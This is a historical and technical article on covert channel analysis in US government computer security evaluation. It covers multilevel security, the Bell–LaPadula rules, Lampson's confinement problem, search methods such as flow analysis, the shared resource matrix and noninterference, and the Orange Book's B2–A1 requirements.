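# Mandatory covert channel analysis in government computer security certification

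## Secret data on shared computers and the channels access rules miss

A covert channel lets one program pass information to another in violation of a computer system's security policy, by means that the system's access rules do not govern. From 1983, vendors who wanted one of the three highest ratings in the US government's evaluation criteria, the Orange Book, had to search for such channels and estimate how fast each could leak information. For the top rating, they also had to use formal (mathematical) methods. The Common Criteria, the international standard that replaced the Orange Book, kept the requirement at first but later dropped it as a separate item. Proposals to certify AI systems have since revived the question of what happens when official approval depends on a demanding technical analysis.

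The requirement originated in time-sharing, which spread during the 1960s. Earlier computers ran users' programs one at a time, and a military installation could protect its secrets largely by controlling who entered the room. Ware (1970), in *Security Controls for Computer Systems*, a report for the Defense Science Board, described isolation as the traditional principle of computer security. Time-sharing undermined isolation because many people used the machine at once, often from distant terminals, and their programs and data sat in main memory together. Weissman (1969), in *Security Controls In The ADEPT 50 Time Sharing System*, listed simultaneous remote users with different access rights among the features that challenged the old "sheltered" computer room.

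The US Air Force's difficulty was that its users were "not uniformly cleared", as Anderson (1972) put it in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*. A clearance is official permission to see information up to a given classification (Confidential, Secret or Top Secret). The Air Force wanted multilevel secure systems, which hold data of several classifications and serve users with different clearances at the same time. No commercial machine was safe enough for that, so commands bought separate computers for separate applications, or cleared every user to the level of the most sensitive data on the machine. Anderson's panel thought its research plan might cut the Air Force's cost of running classified computing by 20 to 40 percent.

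Existing operating systems guarded against accidents, but the panel worried about a malicious user with a legitimate account who wrote programs to defeat the controls. "Tiger teams", groups assigned to break into systems, had succeeded in every attempt the panel knew of. Even a failed attempt would have proved little about a system's security, because the outcome depended on the team's skill.

An honest user could also leak secrets without knowing it. Daniel Edwards of the National Security Agency, a member of the panel, gave the name Trojan horse to a program that does something useful while secretly doing something else. In Anderson's example, from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), a user opens a secret file in a text editor, and the editor copies part of the file to a place where an attacker can read it. File permissions don't prevent this because the editor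 runs with the user's own rights. Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction* explains that on a multilevel machine, a user with a Secret clearance could use this trick to obtain Top Secret information from a colleague.

### Labels, two rules and a kernel

In the 1970s, researchers developed a defense called mandatory access control, which took the decision to release information away from users and their programs. The system labels every user, program and file, and no user can override the fixed rules it applies to those labels. A label consists of a classification level and a set of compartments, such as one for nuclear weapons data. One label dominates another if its level is at least as high and its compartments include all of the other's.

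David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula wrote the most influential version of the rules at Mitre, a research corporation under contract to the Air Force. Their first report, Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, borrowed from general systems theory to give "security" and "compromise" precise meanings. The finished model speaks of subjects, meaning users and the programs that run on their behalf, and objects, such as files. In simplified form it has two rules:

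- **No reading up.** A subject may read an object only if the subject's label dominates the object's.
- **No writing down.** A subject may write to an object only if the object's label dominates the subject's.

The ban on reading up follows ordinary practice for paper documents. The ban on writing down was new, because offices had trusted cleared people not to copy secrets into unclassified files. Nobody could extend that trust to every program. The ban on writing down stops a Trojan horse in a top-secret user's editor from copying the user's files into an unclassified file, though it can still read them.

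Such control made systems less convenient to use. ADEPT-50, the time-sharing system that Weissman's team built in the late 1960s, used an earlier scheme that gave each new file the highest classification of anything its author had opened in the session. It also restricted the file to people who had access to all of those sources. Schaefer, in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, recalls that Pentagon users found the scheme confusing and frustrating because they would create or edit a file, close it, and be unable to open it again.

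To enforce access rules, Anderson's panel adopted the idea of a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program may do. The panel required the mechanism to be tamperproof, impossible for any program to bypass, and small enough to analyze and test completely. The software that implements the reference monitor is called the security kernel.

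Anderson used GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell machines, to show how far existing products were from the ideal. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it suspended the check whenever the operating system acted on the program's behalf. As a result, 200,000 to 300,000 instructions had to be trusted. A demonstration kernel that Mitre wrote for the Air Force had about 1,000, according to *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997). Later kernels were considerably more complex, and Schaefer came to think the panel had been wrong to equate smallness with simplicity.

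The kernel also could not contain everything that enforcement depended on. A program that manages printing has to read top-secret documents and also send unclassified ones to the printer queue, but the ban on writing down prevents a top-secret program from doing both. Designers exempted such programs from the rule and called them trusted subjects. Someone then had to show that each of them kept the levels apart. The trusted computing base, or TCB, is all the hardware and software on which enforcement of the policy depends, including the kernel and the trusted subjects.

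Bell and LaPadula also proved what they called the Basic Security Theorem. If a system starts in a secure state, and every permitted change of state preserves the model's security properties, then the system stays secure. An evaluator could therefore check each kind of state change separately and ignore the endless sequences in which an attacker might combine them. In 1979 Roger Schell, the Air Force officer who had commissioned Anderson's study, concluded that a kernel design that followed such a model was "penetration-proof", as quoted by MacKenzie and Pottinger.

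### How information gets past the rules

The theorem holds for the kinds of access the model represents. Real computers have other ways of carrying information, and Bell and LaPadula added a proviso about them to their result. Sandhu's *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* also places covert channels beyond the scope of such access controls. The term "covert channel" entered the open literature in 1973, in a paper by Butler Lampson of Xerox.

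MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a simple case involving a file lock. A top-secret program and an uncleared program can both access the same unclassified file. The top-secret program may read the file but not write to it, since that would be writing down. The uncleared program may do both. Like any practical multiuser system, the system they share has a lock that prevents one program from changing a file while another is reading it.

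Suppose the top-secret program contains a Trojan horse whose author also wrote the uncleared program. The two programs divide time into short intervals. The top-secret program holds the file open for reading during an interval to send a 1, and leaves the file alone to send a 0. The uncleared program tries to write to the file in each interval, recording a 1 if the system blocks the write and a 0 if the write succeeds. At ten intervals a second, an eight-bit character would take 0.8 seconds to send.

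Both programs obeyed the rules. The top-secret program read an unclassified file, which its label allows, and the uncleared program wrote to a file at its own level. The secret passed between them through the state of the lock. Designers do not think of a lock as a place to keep information, so the model would not normally treat it as an object, and the rules do not apply to it. In a storage channel like this one, one process changes a stored value, directly or indirectly, and another reads it.

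The processor can serve the same purpose. Suppose only two programs are running and both can read the system clock. The program with access to secrets occupies the processor until a chosen moment, then gives it up. The other program notes the time when it gets to run. If the pair can reliably distinguish sixteen moments, each turn carries four bits, since log₂ 16 = 4. This is a timing channel, in which one process affects how long something takes and another measures the time.

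When more people use the machine, other programs also delay the receiver, which makes the signal noisy. Some specialists at first dismissed timing channels for that reason. Tom Van Vleck, who worked on the Multics operating system, told a colleague around 1976 that they were too slow and noisy to matter. A few days later, his friend Bob Mullen showed him two processes exchanging typed text on a Multics machine at MIT under average load. Van Vleck described the demonstration in a 1990 conference poster that the history site Multicians reproduces.

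Mullen's programs exploited the way Multics moved data between disk and main memory. The sender signaled by reading or not reading certain pages of a public file. The receiver then read the same pages and timed each one, because a page already in memory arrived sooner than one the system had to fetch. A phrase typed into one process came out of the other a few seconds later, with an occasional X where the two had lost synchronization. The transfer ran at about the speed of a teletype, although neither man calculated the rate. Noise lowers a channel's maximum rate, but suitable coding allows reliable communication at any rate below that maximum, so Mullen went a little too far when he argued that noise was irrelevant. Specialists call the maximum rate, in bits per second, the channel's bandwidth; information theorists call it capacity.

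Van Vleck concluded that any resource that programs share dynamically is a channel. If one program can get a different result, or wait a different length of time, because of what another does, information can pass between them. Closing the channel means giving up some of the benefit of sharing. To hide the demand for processor time, for example, a scheduler would have to reserve fixed slots for the higher levels and let the processor idle when they had no work. Another countermeasure, returning false clock readings, would interfere with legitimate programs. The developers of a security kernel for IBM's System/370 decided that in practice they could at best reduce their channels to "acceptable bandwidths". Once designers accepted that some channels would remain, they needed to know which ones existed and how fast each could leak information.

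Van Vleck doubted that the ban on writing down made sense if timing channels stayed open. He proposed examining application programs for Trojan horses before allowing them to run on classified data. A site that ran only harmless programs would have no senders. He acknowledged that this would not stop a malicious user from writing a sender at the classified level unless the site banned programming there. His scheme would also give up a central aim of the kernel approach, to let people run unexamined applications safely. Sites acquire new applications all the time, and each one would need inspection.

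### Why the problem belongs to mandatory policies

Covert channels matter only where the policy is mandatory. Under discretionary access control, which most computers use, the owner of a file decides who may read it, and a program that runs for the owner can make the same choice. Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, the government's handbook on the subject, points out that the operating system cannot determine whether such a program is releasing information with the owner's approval. A Trojan horse can copy the file or send it in a message. It does not need a slow signal through a file lock, so closing the lock channel would not protect the owner.

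The policy also determines which flows count as covert. Gligor compares a policy that forbids all communication between two programs with a multilevel policy that permits messages from the lower program to the higher one. A mechanism that carries information upward violates the first policy but is authorized under the second. MacKenzie and Pottinger call "covert channel" a slippery term because it covers whatever the security model has left out.

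Covert channels are usually a concern for secrecy, but they also threaten mandatory rules that protect data from corruption. In one of Gligor's examples, an untrusted accounts program that prints checks receives covert instructions from a user who has no authority over payments.

Covert channel analysis protects trustworthy users from untrustworthy programs and does not cover leaks by people with legitimate access. Van Vleck noted that a spy can memorize a secret and type it into an unclassified file. Gligor excludes channels that only administrators or operators could exploit, because such people usually have more effective ways to disclose information.

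### Evaluation, certification and accreditation

Anderson's panel used "certify" simply to mean being convinced that a system was secure. In the Orange Book, the Department of Defense (1985) later separated three official steps. Evaluation rates a commercial product against published criteria, regardless of where a customer will use it. Certification is a technical judgment of whether an installed system's security measures suit a specific mission and environment. Accreditation is a responsible official's formal decision to let the system handle classified information.

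A highly rated operating system could therefore fail certification at a particular site, for instance because of how the site had connected it to other machines. The Department of Defense stated that a product evaluation was not a certification or accreditation, although the evaluation report could serve as evidence for both. Covert channel analysis was mainly part of product evaluation. In the sections that follow, "certification" refers more loosely to the whole regime, from the published criteria to the permission to operate.

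## Methods for finding covert channels, 1973–1983

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973), which introduced the term "covert channel", was about commercial computing. Lampson considered a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. The customer can tell from wrong answers that the program has done its job badly, but there is usually no sign that it has secretly passed the data to the program's owner. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

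Some of the leaks he listed are obvious. The program can keep the data until its owner next calls it, write the data to a file in the owner's directory, or send the owner a message. Others are harder to spot. The owner receives a copy of the customer's bill, so the program can encode data in the amount charged. It can also vary how much it computes between disk operations, and a program running at the same time can detect the change in the machine's performance.

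Lampson's list of leaks also included the file lock. His version used three files, one for the bit and one for each program to signal that it was ready. The sender sets the data file and then its own signal. The receiver copies the bit and signals back, and both signals return to zero before the next bit. The two programs can therefore communicate at any speed without a shared timetable.

Lampson used "covert" more narrowly than later specialists did, only for channels that nobody intended to carry information at all, such as a program's effect on system load. He classed the file lock as a storage channel and the bill as a "legitimate" channel. In today's terms, his covert channels are mostly timing channels.

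A borrowed program that was forbidden to call any other program would be confined, but it could hardly use the operating system. The customer therefore had to trust the operating system, whose designers would have to list every possible channel and block each one. Blocking a covert channel might mean slowing the program down or generating spurious disk accesses. A customer who could tolerate some leakage might settle for limiting each channel's capacity, which would require fewer resources. Lampson thought blocking was feasible in principle, but doubted that there was "any rigorous way of identifying every channel" in a system of even moderate complexity.

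### From confinement to military labels

Two years later, Steven Lipner of Mitre connected the problem with the military's access rules in *A Comment on the Confinement Problem*. He proposed proving that an operating system stops borrowed programs from writing to storage in violation of a formal security policy. If designers identified and labeled every place where a program could store information, the rules would cover Lampson's storage channels. Channels that relied on time were harder to close. The system would have to give each program a virtual clock that advanced only with that program's activity, and the user could still look at a clock on the wall. Lipner expected virtual clocks to slow the system unreasonably.

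Lipner had written that either the ban on writing down or the "high-water mark" rule, ADEPT-50's scheme for classifying new files, would solve the confinement problem for storage channels. Saltzer (1975), in *A Note on Lipner's Comment on the Confinement Problem*, an informal working paper at MIT, pointed out that the high-water mark rule could itself open a channel. If lower-level programs can detect that a file exists, whatever its label, a confined program can send a ten-bit message by creating between 0 and 1,023 files for a lower-level program to count.

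Saltzer thought the ban on writing down avoided this difficulty, because it appeared to prohibit creating objects that lower levels could detect. But a system proved to obey the ban could still have other channels. In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, Millen recalls a meeting at Mitre about an experimental security kernel for the PDP-11/45. He had just proved that the kernel satisfied the Bell–LaPadula model. The kernel's designer, Lee Schiller, then explained how a high-level process could signal to a lower one by using up the disk quota. The proof covered only access to the objects in the model, which did not include the disk quota.

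A larger project, KVM/370, met the same problem in a commercial operating system. It added a security kernel to IBM's VM/370, which gave each user a simulated computer called a virtual machine. The work began as a small research project in 1976, and the System Development Corporation started the implementation in 1978 (Gold, Linde and Cudney, 1984, *KVM/370 in Retrospect*). *Communication Between Virtual Machines Using the CPU* (Bishop, 1999), a database entry on the flaw, explains that the virtual machines, which shared a real processor, could communicate if the scheduler allocated processor time according to need. The only remedy the entry gives is to share no resources among virtual machines, which would remove much of the reason for having them.

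This project's developers settled in 1977 for "acceptable bandwidths". MacKenzie and Pottinger report that attempts to block covert channels, typically by giving each program its own simulated version of a shared resource, often slowed the system badly for legitimate users. The conclusion came from engineering experience, and not everyone accepted it. Millen mentions a later design by Norman Proctor and Peter Neumann for a disk server that would share data between levels efficiently with no covert channels. Nobody built it, so their claim was never tested in practice.

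### The undecidability result of 1976

In 1976, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no algorithm can decide the "safety" of every protection system. MacKenzie and Pottinger take this to show that Lampson's confinement problem is unsolvable in the most general case. They compare it to the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop, which no algorithm can answer for all programs.

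The theorem applies to a model in which users hold rights to objects, such as the right to read a file, and commands can change who holds which rights. A configuration is safe if a given user can never acquire a particular right to a particular object. A system that is safe in this sense can still leak information, because a covert channel does not require anyone to acquire a right. In the disk quota example, the low-level process receives the bits without ever gaining permission to read a secret file, and the record of who may read what stays the same.

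The result rules out only a single algorithm that works for every system under the model's general assumptions, and Harrison and colleagues also showed that restricted cases are decidable. The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* notes that in the same year Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a specific system in which an algorithm could decide the question in time proportional to the system's size. On a multilevel machine, fixed labels largely determine who can acquire access to what. The theorem therefore gave no reason to stop looking for covert channels in a particular kernel. Lampson's practical doubt that anyone could be sure a list of channels was complete still remained.

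### A small example

Over the following years, researchers developed three systematic methods of searching. They are easiest to compare on a very small system, invented here for the purpose. Two processes share it: High, whose label is Secret, and Low, whose label is Unclassified. The trusted computing base (TCB) keeps a table with room for four short notes and a variable, `used`, that counts the occupied slots. There are three commands:

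- `add` stores a note under the caller's label and replies "done". If `used` is already 4, it stores nothing and replies "full".
- `remove` deletes the caller's oldest note, if there is one, and reduces `used` by one.
- `read` returns, oldest first, the notes whose labels the caller's label dominates.

These commands obey both access rules. Low cannot read High's notes, and High cannot store a note under Low's label. But High can still send bits to Low. Low first adds three notes. High then adds a note to send a 1, or does nothing to send a 0. Low tries to add a fourth note, and records a 1 if the reply is "full" or a 0 if it is "done". Each process then removes any note it added after the first three, and they repeat these steps for the next bit.

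*Multics Technical Bulletin 696* describes a real example of what Gligor calls a resource-exhaustion channel. A low-level process requests a new record on a disk to find out whether a high-level process has filled the disk.

Such a channel consists of a variable inside the TCB, the operations that can alter it, and the operations that reveal something about its value. Anyone can find these parts by inspection in a system with three commands. But according to Gligor, about ten to forty Unix system calls can alter or view a typical variable of this kind, so analysts needed a procedure for finding the channels.

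### Information-flow analysis

Dorothy Denning and Jonathan Millen laid the foundations of information-flow analysis in 1976. The analyst works through a program or specification and notes which variables can influence which others. The statement `a := b` copies the value of b into a, so information flows from b to a. If the system is secure, the label of a must dominate the label of b:

level(a) ≥ level(b)

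Here ≥ means "dominates". If b is a constant, there is no flow, because a constant tells nobody anything new.

Conditions create less obvious flows. In `if v = k then w := b`, information flows from b to w, but also from v to w. Someone who sees whether w has changed may be able to tell whether v was equal to k. That remains true even if b is a constant. The statement therefore yields two requirements:

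level(w) ≥ level(b) and level(w) ≥ level(v)

The analyst combines the formulas for all the statements along a path through the program and tries to prove the result, usually with a theorem prover (software that constructs or checks mathematical proofs). Any formula left unproved indicates a possible channel, which a person then examines.

In the example, the part of `add` that matters is:

`if used = 4 then reply := "full" else begin used := used + 1; reply := "done" end`

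Both replies are constants, but the condition determines which one the caller gets. Information therefore flows from `used` to the reply. The reply has the caller's label, so when Low calls the command, the analyst must prove that Low ≥ level(`used`). There is also a flow in the other direction. The count goes up because a process chose to issue the command, so it carries information about that choice. When High is the caller, security requires level(`used`) ≥ High. Together, the two requirements give:

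Low ≥ level(`used`) ≥ High

This is false, and no label for `used` would make it true. The failed proof shows the channel's variable and the command at each end.

Richard Feiertag of the research institute SRI developed an influential tool that applied this kind of analysis to formal specifications. The method needs text whose statements all have precise meanings, such as a formal specification or source code, so it does not work on a description in English. Most early tools took a formal top-level specification, which describes in a mathematical language what the TCB does at its interface. Millen remarks that no real programmer liked writing such specifications, and that people used the tools only a few times.

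The tools also raised many false alarms. The `read` command contains a statement equivalent to:

`if level(caller) ≥ level(note) then reply := note`

Information flows from the note to the reply. For the case in which Low is the caller and the note belongs to High, the tool must prove that Low ≥ High, and it fails. The condition in the same statement prevents that case from ever occurring, but an analysis based only on the statement's form doesn't take the condition's meaning into account. It therefore reports a false illegal flow, one that cannot leak anything when the system runs.

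Gligor, following the computer scientist Richard Kemmerer, attributes the problem to the labels. Files have labels, but covert channels use internal variables that people don't normally regard as data. The appropriate label for such a variable can change depending on which process last used it. When an analyst gives the variable one fixed label in order to apply the method, harmless flows can look illegal. In one test, a flow tool reported 117 illegal flows in a program of about twenty lines, and all but one were false. Someone still had to examine each report, which made the method laborious even when the theorem prover did the routine work.

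A clean result from analyzing a specification covers only what the specification describes. Specifications often leave out code for auditing, debugging and measuring performance because designers consider it irrelevant to the security policy, but the variables in that code may still carry signals. Programs also use pointers, which allow two names to refer to the same place in memory, so a change made under one name appears under the other. A top-level specification may not show this. As late as 1993, there was no formal method for demonstrating that the flows in a specification matched those in the finished code.

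### The shared resource matrix

Kemmerer's shared resource matrix, published in 1983, does not require the analyst to give internal variables a label. The analyst first lists the operations that users can call and the variables, or attributes of shared resources, that these operations can read or modify. The operations form the rows of a table and the attributes form the columns. An R in a cell means that the operation reads the attribute, and an M means that it modifies it. For the example, the matrix looks like this, with parentheses around entries that come from the next step:

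| Command | `used` | Stored notes |
|---|---|---|
| `add` | R, M | (R), M |
| `remove` | R, M | R, M |
| `read` | (R) | R |

The analyst next adds indirect reads, a step mathematicians call taking the transitive closure. The `read` command does not check `used`, but it does read the stored notes, and whether `add` stores a note depends on `used`. A process that calls `read` can therefore learn something about `used`, so the analyst adds an R for `read` in the column for `used`. Similarly, `remove` changes `used` only if the caller has a note, and `add` reads `used`, so the analyst adds an R for `add` in the column for stored notes. The analyst repeats this step until there is nothing more to add.

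Suppose a designer tried to close the channel by making `add` always reply "done", even when the table was full. Low could still call `read` afterward to see whether its new note was there. The indirect R in the matrix records that route.

The analyst then examines each column that contains both an R and an M, and considers which processes could be at either end. Kemmerer's method assigns one of four labels:

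- **L** means that the two processes already have a legal channel. When Low changes the count and High observes it, nothing improper happens, because Low is allowed to send messages to High.
- **N** means that the receiver gains no useful information. High can store a note and Low can call `read`, but the command does not return High's text to Low.
- **S** means that the sender and the receiver are the same process.
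- **P** means a potential covert channel. High can change `used` with `add` or `remove`, and Low can detect the change with `add` or `read`.

Finally, the analyst looks for an actual sequence of operations that would use each potential channel to carry a bit. Some potential channels have none. In Unix, for instance, the system calls for reading and writing files share an internal routine. Gligor points out that some flows in that routine occur only when it is writing. An analyst who examines the routine on its own will see these flows, but a program reading a file can never trigger them.

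The matrix produces false alarms because it records that an operation reads or modifies something, but not under what conditions or how. The N in the example is one case. Others can result from how finely the analyst divides the system into columns. The Unix call `fork`, which starts a new process, changes some counters in the system's table of open files but does not take up an entry. If the whole table has a single column, `fork` appears able to signal by filling the table, but this apparent channel disappears if the counters have their own column.

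The method works on formal specifications, source code or ordinary English. Millen says programmers preferred it to flow analysis because they could apply it with only a summary of the system's commands, though he does not recommend this. A manual may not mention that a command checks an internal table, and the matrix will lack an entry as a result. Source code would supply the missing detail, but someone had to build the matrix by hand, which was slow and prone to error. When Gligor wrote his handbook in 1993, he knew of no tool that could build one from the source code of a TCB.

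### Noninterference and unwinding

Flow analysis and the matrix both trace possible routes through a system, whereas Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer started from the effects a user can observe. In 1982, they published a general definition of one user sending no information to another, extending a more restricted definition by Feiertag. Under their definition, there is no channel from the first user to the second if nothing the first does changes what the second sees.

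The definition treats the TCB as an abstract machine. Requests from users are its inputs, replies are its outputs, and the values of its internal variables make up its state. Let X and Y be two processes, and let w be any sequence of inputs that begins when the machine starts and ends with an input from Y. Write Y(w) for the output that Y receives in response to that last input. To purge X from the sequence, delete all of X's inputs and leave the others in order. The result is w/X. Then X is noninterfering with Y if, for every such sequence w:

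Y(w) = Y(w/X)

The four-slot table fails this test. If High adds one note and then Low adds four, Low's last request gets the reply "full". If we purge High's input, the same request gets the reply "done". Since the replies differ, High interferes with Low.

In that sequence, Low's first three requests get the reply "done" whether or not High has acted, and only the fourth reply depends on High's action. An analyst who compared only the first reply after each of High's inputs would miss the interference. The definition covers such delayed effects because the equation must hold for every possible sequence.

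Nobody can check an unlimited number of sequences one by one. In 1984, Goguen and Meseguer published an "unwinding theorem" that replaces the condition on whole histories with a condition on single steps. Two states of the machine are Y-equivalent if they give Y the same output for the same input, and if any input takes them to states that are also Y-equivalent. The theorem states that X is noninterfering with Y if and only if every input from X takes each state to one that is Y-equivalent to it. As with Bell and LaPadula's theorem, the analyst can check each command separately.

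It remains to find out which states are equivalent. The usual approach is to label the variables and assume that Y can see only those whose labels Y's own label dominates. Two states then count as equivalent for Y if all the variables visible to Y have the same values in both. According to Gligor, the analyst has to prove three things:

1. Any value that the TCB returns to Y depends only on variables visible to Y.
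2. An input from a higher-level process does not change any variable visible to Y.
3. Every input turns equivalent states into equivalent states, so that hidden variables never affect visible ones.

The difficulty with the table is again how to label `used`. If `used` has Low's label, High's `add` command violates the second condition because it changes `used`. If `used` has High's label, the first condition fails because the reply Low receives depends on a variable that should be hidden from Low. The third condition also fails, because the hidden count determines whether Low's note enters the table.

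Changing the design to give each level its own count and a quota of two notes can satisfy all three conditions. The replies Low receives then depend only on Low's count and notes, which High cannot affect. Low's third attempt to add a note gets the reply "full" whether or not High has been active. However, neither level can use slots that the other leaves empty. Gligor notes that dividing resources by level removes some real channels in the same way, where users can accept this limit.

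The equation Y(w) = Y(w/X) raises no false alarms about the machine it describes, because Y can observe any difference between the two sides. False alarms return when the analyst uses labels to decide what Y can see. Suppose the TCB also counts all the notes anyone has ever added, and no command reveals that total. If the analyst labels the total as visible to Low, High's `add` command violates the second condition, although no information reaches Low. A higher label removes the problem, but on a real system the right label may be much harder to find. Millen considered this difficulty the main practical weakness of unwinding, and said that a poor choice of labels brought back the same false flows that the earlier tools reported.

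Noninterference also required a formal specification, or possibly source code, and proofs by hand were impractical for a large TCB. Gligor considered the method better suited to showing that trusted processes were isolated from one another than to analyzing a kernel with many shared variables. It could prove that a well-separated component had no channels in the model. In a kernel with unavoidable channels, the proof would fail at each one, and analysts had to calculate separately how fast each could leak information.

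### Timing channels that the specification leaves out

Each of these methods works on a description of the system, and most descriptions give an operation's results but not how long it takes. Suppose the code for `add` in the repaired table examines the four slots in order until it finds a free one, and each level may use any two. If High's notes occupy the first two slots, Low's request takes slightly longer. Low gets the same reply in either case, so the system still satisfies Y(w) = Y(w/X), but Low can learn what High has done by timing the reply.

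An analyst could correct this omission by making the duration of each command part of its output. Channels in the hardware are harder to include in the analysis. Gligor describes a computer in which two processors reach the main memory over a shared bus, a set of wires that only one of them can use at a time. High and Low run on different processors and agree on a series of moments. At each moment, High executes instructions that use memory to send a 1, or avoids them to send a 0. Low times a standard set of its own memory instructions, which take longer when High is using the bus.

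Giving each processor a cache, a small fast memory of its own, reduces competition for the bus but doesn't close the channel, because the two programs can fill their caches and keep competing.

High can signal in this way using ordinary processor instructions, without calling the TCB. The TCB's specification contains no statement about the bus, so flow analysis produces no formula to prove. The matrix has no row for an ordinary memory instruction and no column for the state of the bus. In the noninterference model, High's use of the bus is not an input, so there is nothing to purge.

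An analyst who knew about the bus could add it to the model, but would then have to describe its behavior over time, and would still miss any shared component nobody had thought of. Gligor believed that some channels of this kind will exist under any TCB specification as long as processes share processors, buses, memory and other hardware. He advised that a complete analysis should cover hardware as well as software, but when he wrote in 1993, analysts had done little practical work on hardware.

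## How the requirement was written into the Orange Book, 1979–1985

For most of the 1970s, the US government expected to obtain multilevel secure systems by paying contractors to build them. Anderson's panel had assumed that the Air Force would complete the research, write a specification and invite bids. By the end of the decade, the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, was paying for all or part of at least four secure operating systems, including KVM/370, according to Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*. The research contractors doing the work had not yet addressed how to turn their systems into commercial products.

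In the late 1970s, the department changed its approach. It would publish criteria, computer companies would design products to meet them, and government staff would rate the results. Stephen Walker, who moved from ARPA to the Office of the Secretary of Defense in 1978, led the change, although Lipner could not establish exactly what prompted it. Schaefer, who helped write the criteria, says one reason was that the department's special-purpose systems became fragile as manufacturers discontinued the hardware and the original developers moved on. Under the new plan, vendors would maintain secure products as part of their normal business. The government would evaluate the products free of charge and publish a list of them for purchasing officers.

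Walker wanted to put the evaluators in the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency. The National Security Agency (NSA) usually told manufacturers of encryption equipment exactly what to build and kept the work secret, whereas Walker hoped to persuade companies to add security to products they would sell to anyone. MacKenzie and Pottinger recount a meeting in August 1980 at which the NSA's director, Bobby Inman, pounded his desk and threatened to go to the president to stop Walker. Inman then offered to host the center at the NSA and agreed that it would not work in the agency's traditional way. The center, which became the National Computer Security Center, opened there in 1981 with Roger Schell as deputy director.

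### From Nibaldi's levels to the published criteria

The center inherited a scheme that Grace Nibaldi of Mitre had drawn up in October 1979. The year before, a panel at a National Bureau of Standards workshop had sorted security features and supporting evidence into eight separate scales, but had not said how to evaluate a product against them. Nibaldi arranged the requirements into seven levels, numbered 0 to 6, each of which included everything in the level below. Extensive mandatory access control began at Level 2. The top three levels required verification, first of the design, then of the software, and finally of the hardware mechanisms on which security depended.

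At Level 4, Nibaldi's system had to be able to audit the use of storage channels by recording events from which someone might later detect a leak. She expected formal verification or penetration attempts to reveal such channels. Removing them, however, might prevent the system from allocating its resources efficiently. An audit could at least show afterward where a leak had come from and how serious it was. From an early stage, therefore, the government's plans included tolerating some channels and monitoring them.

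Some specialists objected to fixed levels. Anne-Marie Claybrook, also of Mitre, proposed that developers choose requirements from separate lists to suit the intended application. For example, a system that let remote users submit only predefined transactions might not need every protection needed by a system open to programmers. Schell replied that procurement officers knew how to specify a purchase but could not be expected to compare competing technical designs. He said they needed a ranked list so they could ask for a given rating or better.

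Schell won the argument, so covert channel analysis came as part of a class, together with requirements for the system's structure, documentation and testing. A vendor could not offer it separately to customers who might want it. The Common Criteria later returned to something closer to Claybrook's menu.

In May 1982 the center released the first public draft, which people called the Blue Book after its powder-blue cover. It had eight classes, from least to most secure: D, C1, C2, B1, B2, B3, A1 and A2. At Schell's suggestion, the drafters tried to name a real system or development project to illustrate each class. For B2 they chose the commercial version of Multics, with its mandatory access controls and some additional attention to storage channels, and for B3, a redesign of Multics that the Air Force had begun but never finished. KVM/370 was among the candidates for A1, and they had no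 candidate for A2.

The Blue Book's B2 requirement differed from the one the center eventually published. In the draft, the trusted computing base (TCB) had to enforce "information flow security". The rule covered items such as the number of free disk pages and replies such as "out of space", which make up a resource-exhaustion channel. Taken literally, it would have required vendors to close channels that KVM/370's developers had found impractical to close. The draft also called for auditing any channel faster than "some clearly identified small bandwidth", but gave no figure.

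The center received enough comments on the draft to fill several file drawers. Readers complained about imprecise language, and some asked for guidelines on particular subjects, including covert channels. Vendors lobbied for wording that would give their own products the best possible rating, though Schaefer credits them with helping to remove ambiguous or impossible requirements. After three more drafts, the center published the criteria on August 15, 1983, in the orange cover that gave the book its name.

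By then the drafters had removed the example systems. Lipner, who had reviewed the text while working for the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment, thought this left evaluators to interpret the requirements without reference to real products. Schaefer recalls that the drafters believed their wording was precise and learned only from experience that it was not. He adds that nobody with a background in contract law helped write or formally review the text.

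The Department of Defense adopted the criteria as a formal standard, with a few changes, on December 26, 1985. From then on, defense organizations had to use them when evaluating the technical security of systems for classified and other sensitive information. The standard did not require companies to submit products or to aim for a particular class.

### What classes B2, B3 and A1 required

The Department of Defense reserved class D for products that failed to meet the requirements of a higher class. The two C classes covered discretionary controls, and B1 added labels and mandatory access control. B2 was the first class to require covert channel analysis, and B3 and A1 extended the requirement as shown below. A descriptive top-level specification describes the interface of the trusted computing base (TCB) in ordinary prose.

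| Subject | B2 | B3 | A1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | A thorough search for storage channels | A thorough search for storage and timing channels | As B3, with formal methods; informal methods may identify timing channels |
| Bandwidth | The maximum for each channel found, by measurement or engineering estimate | As B2, now including timing channels | As B3 |
| Audit | The ability to record events that may be part of the use of known storage channels | As B2, plus an alert when suspicious security events accumulate | As B3 |
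| Channels that remain | An account of the tradeoffs in restricting them, and the bandwidth of storage channels that auditing cannot detect | As B2 | As B3, plus a justification for leaving them in the system |
| Testing | Results showing how well the vendor's methods reduce bandwidth | As B2 | As B3 |
| Specification | A formal model of the security policy and an accurate descriptive top-level specification | As B2, plus a convincing argument that the specification fits the model | As B3, plus a formal top-level specification and evidence that it fits the model |

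A vendor had to look for covert channels, find out how fast they were, and explain what it had done about them, but no class required it to eliminate every channel, or even every fast one. The figures for acceptable rates appeared in a guideline in the second part of the book, outside the requirements for the classes.

The word "thorough" left room for disagreement. Gligor later advised vendors to use a method that independent evaluators could repeat on the same source material with the same results, because he thought the evidence would otherwise lack credibility. The advice was not binding since, as he noted in his handbook, only the original criteria determined whether a product complied.

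A vendor could earn a B2 rating without searching for timing channels, so the required analysis would not have covered Mullen's demonstration on Multics. At B3 the vendor had to find and measure timing channels, but the audit requirement still applied only to storage channels. It covered only the ability to audit, and did not require the site that bought the system to turn auditing on.

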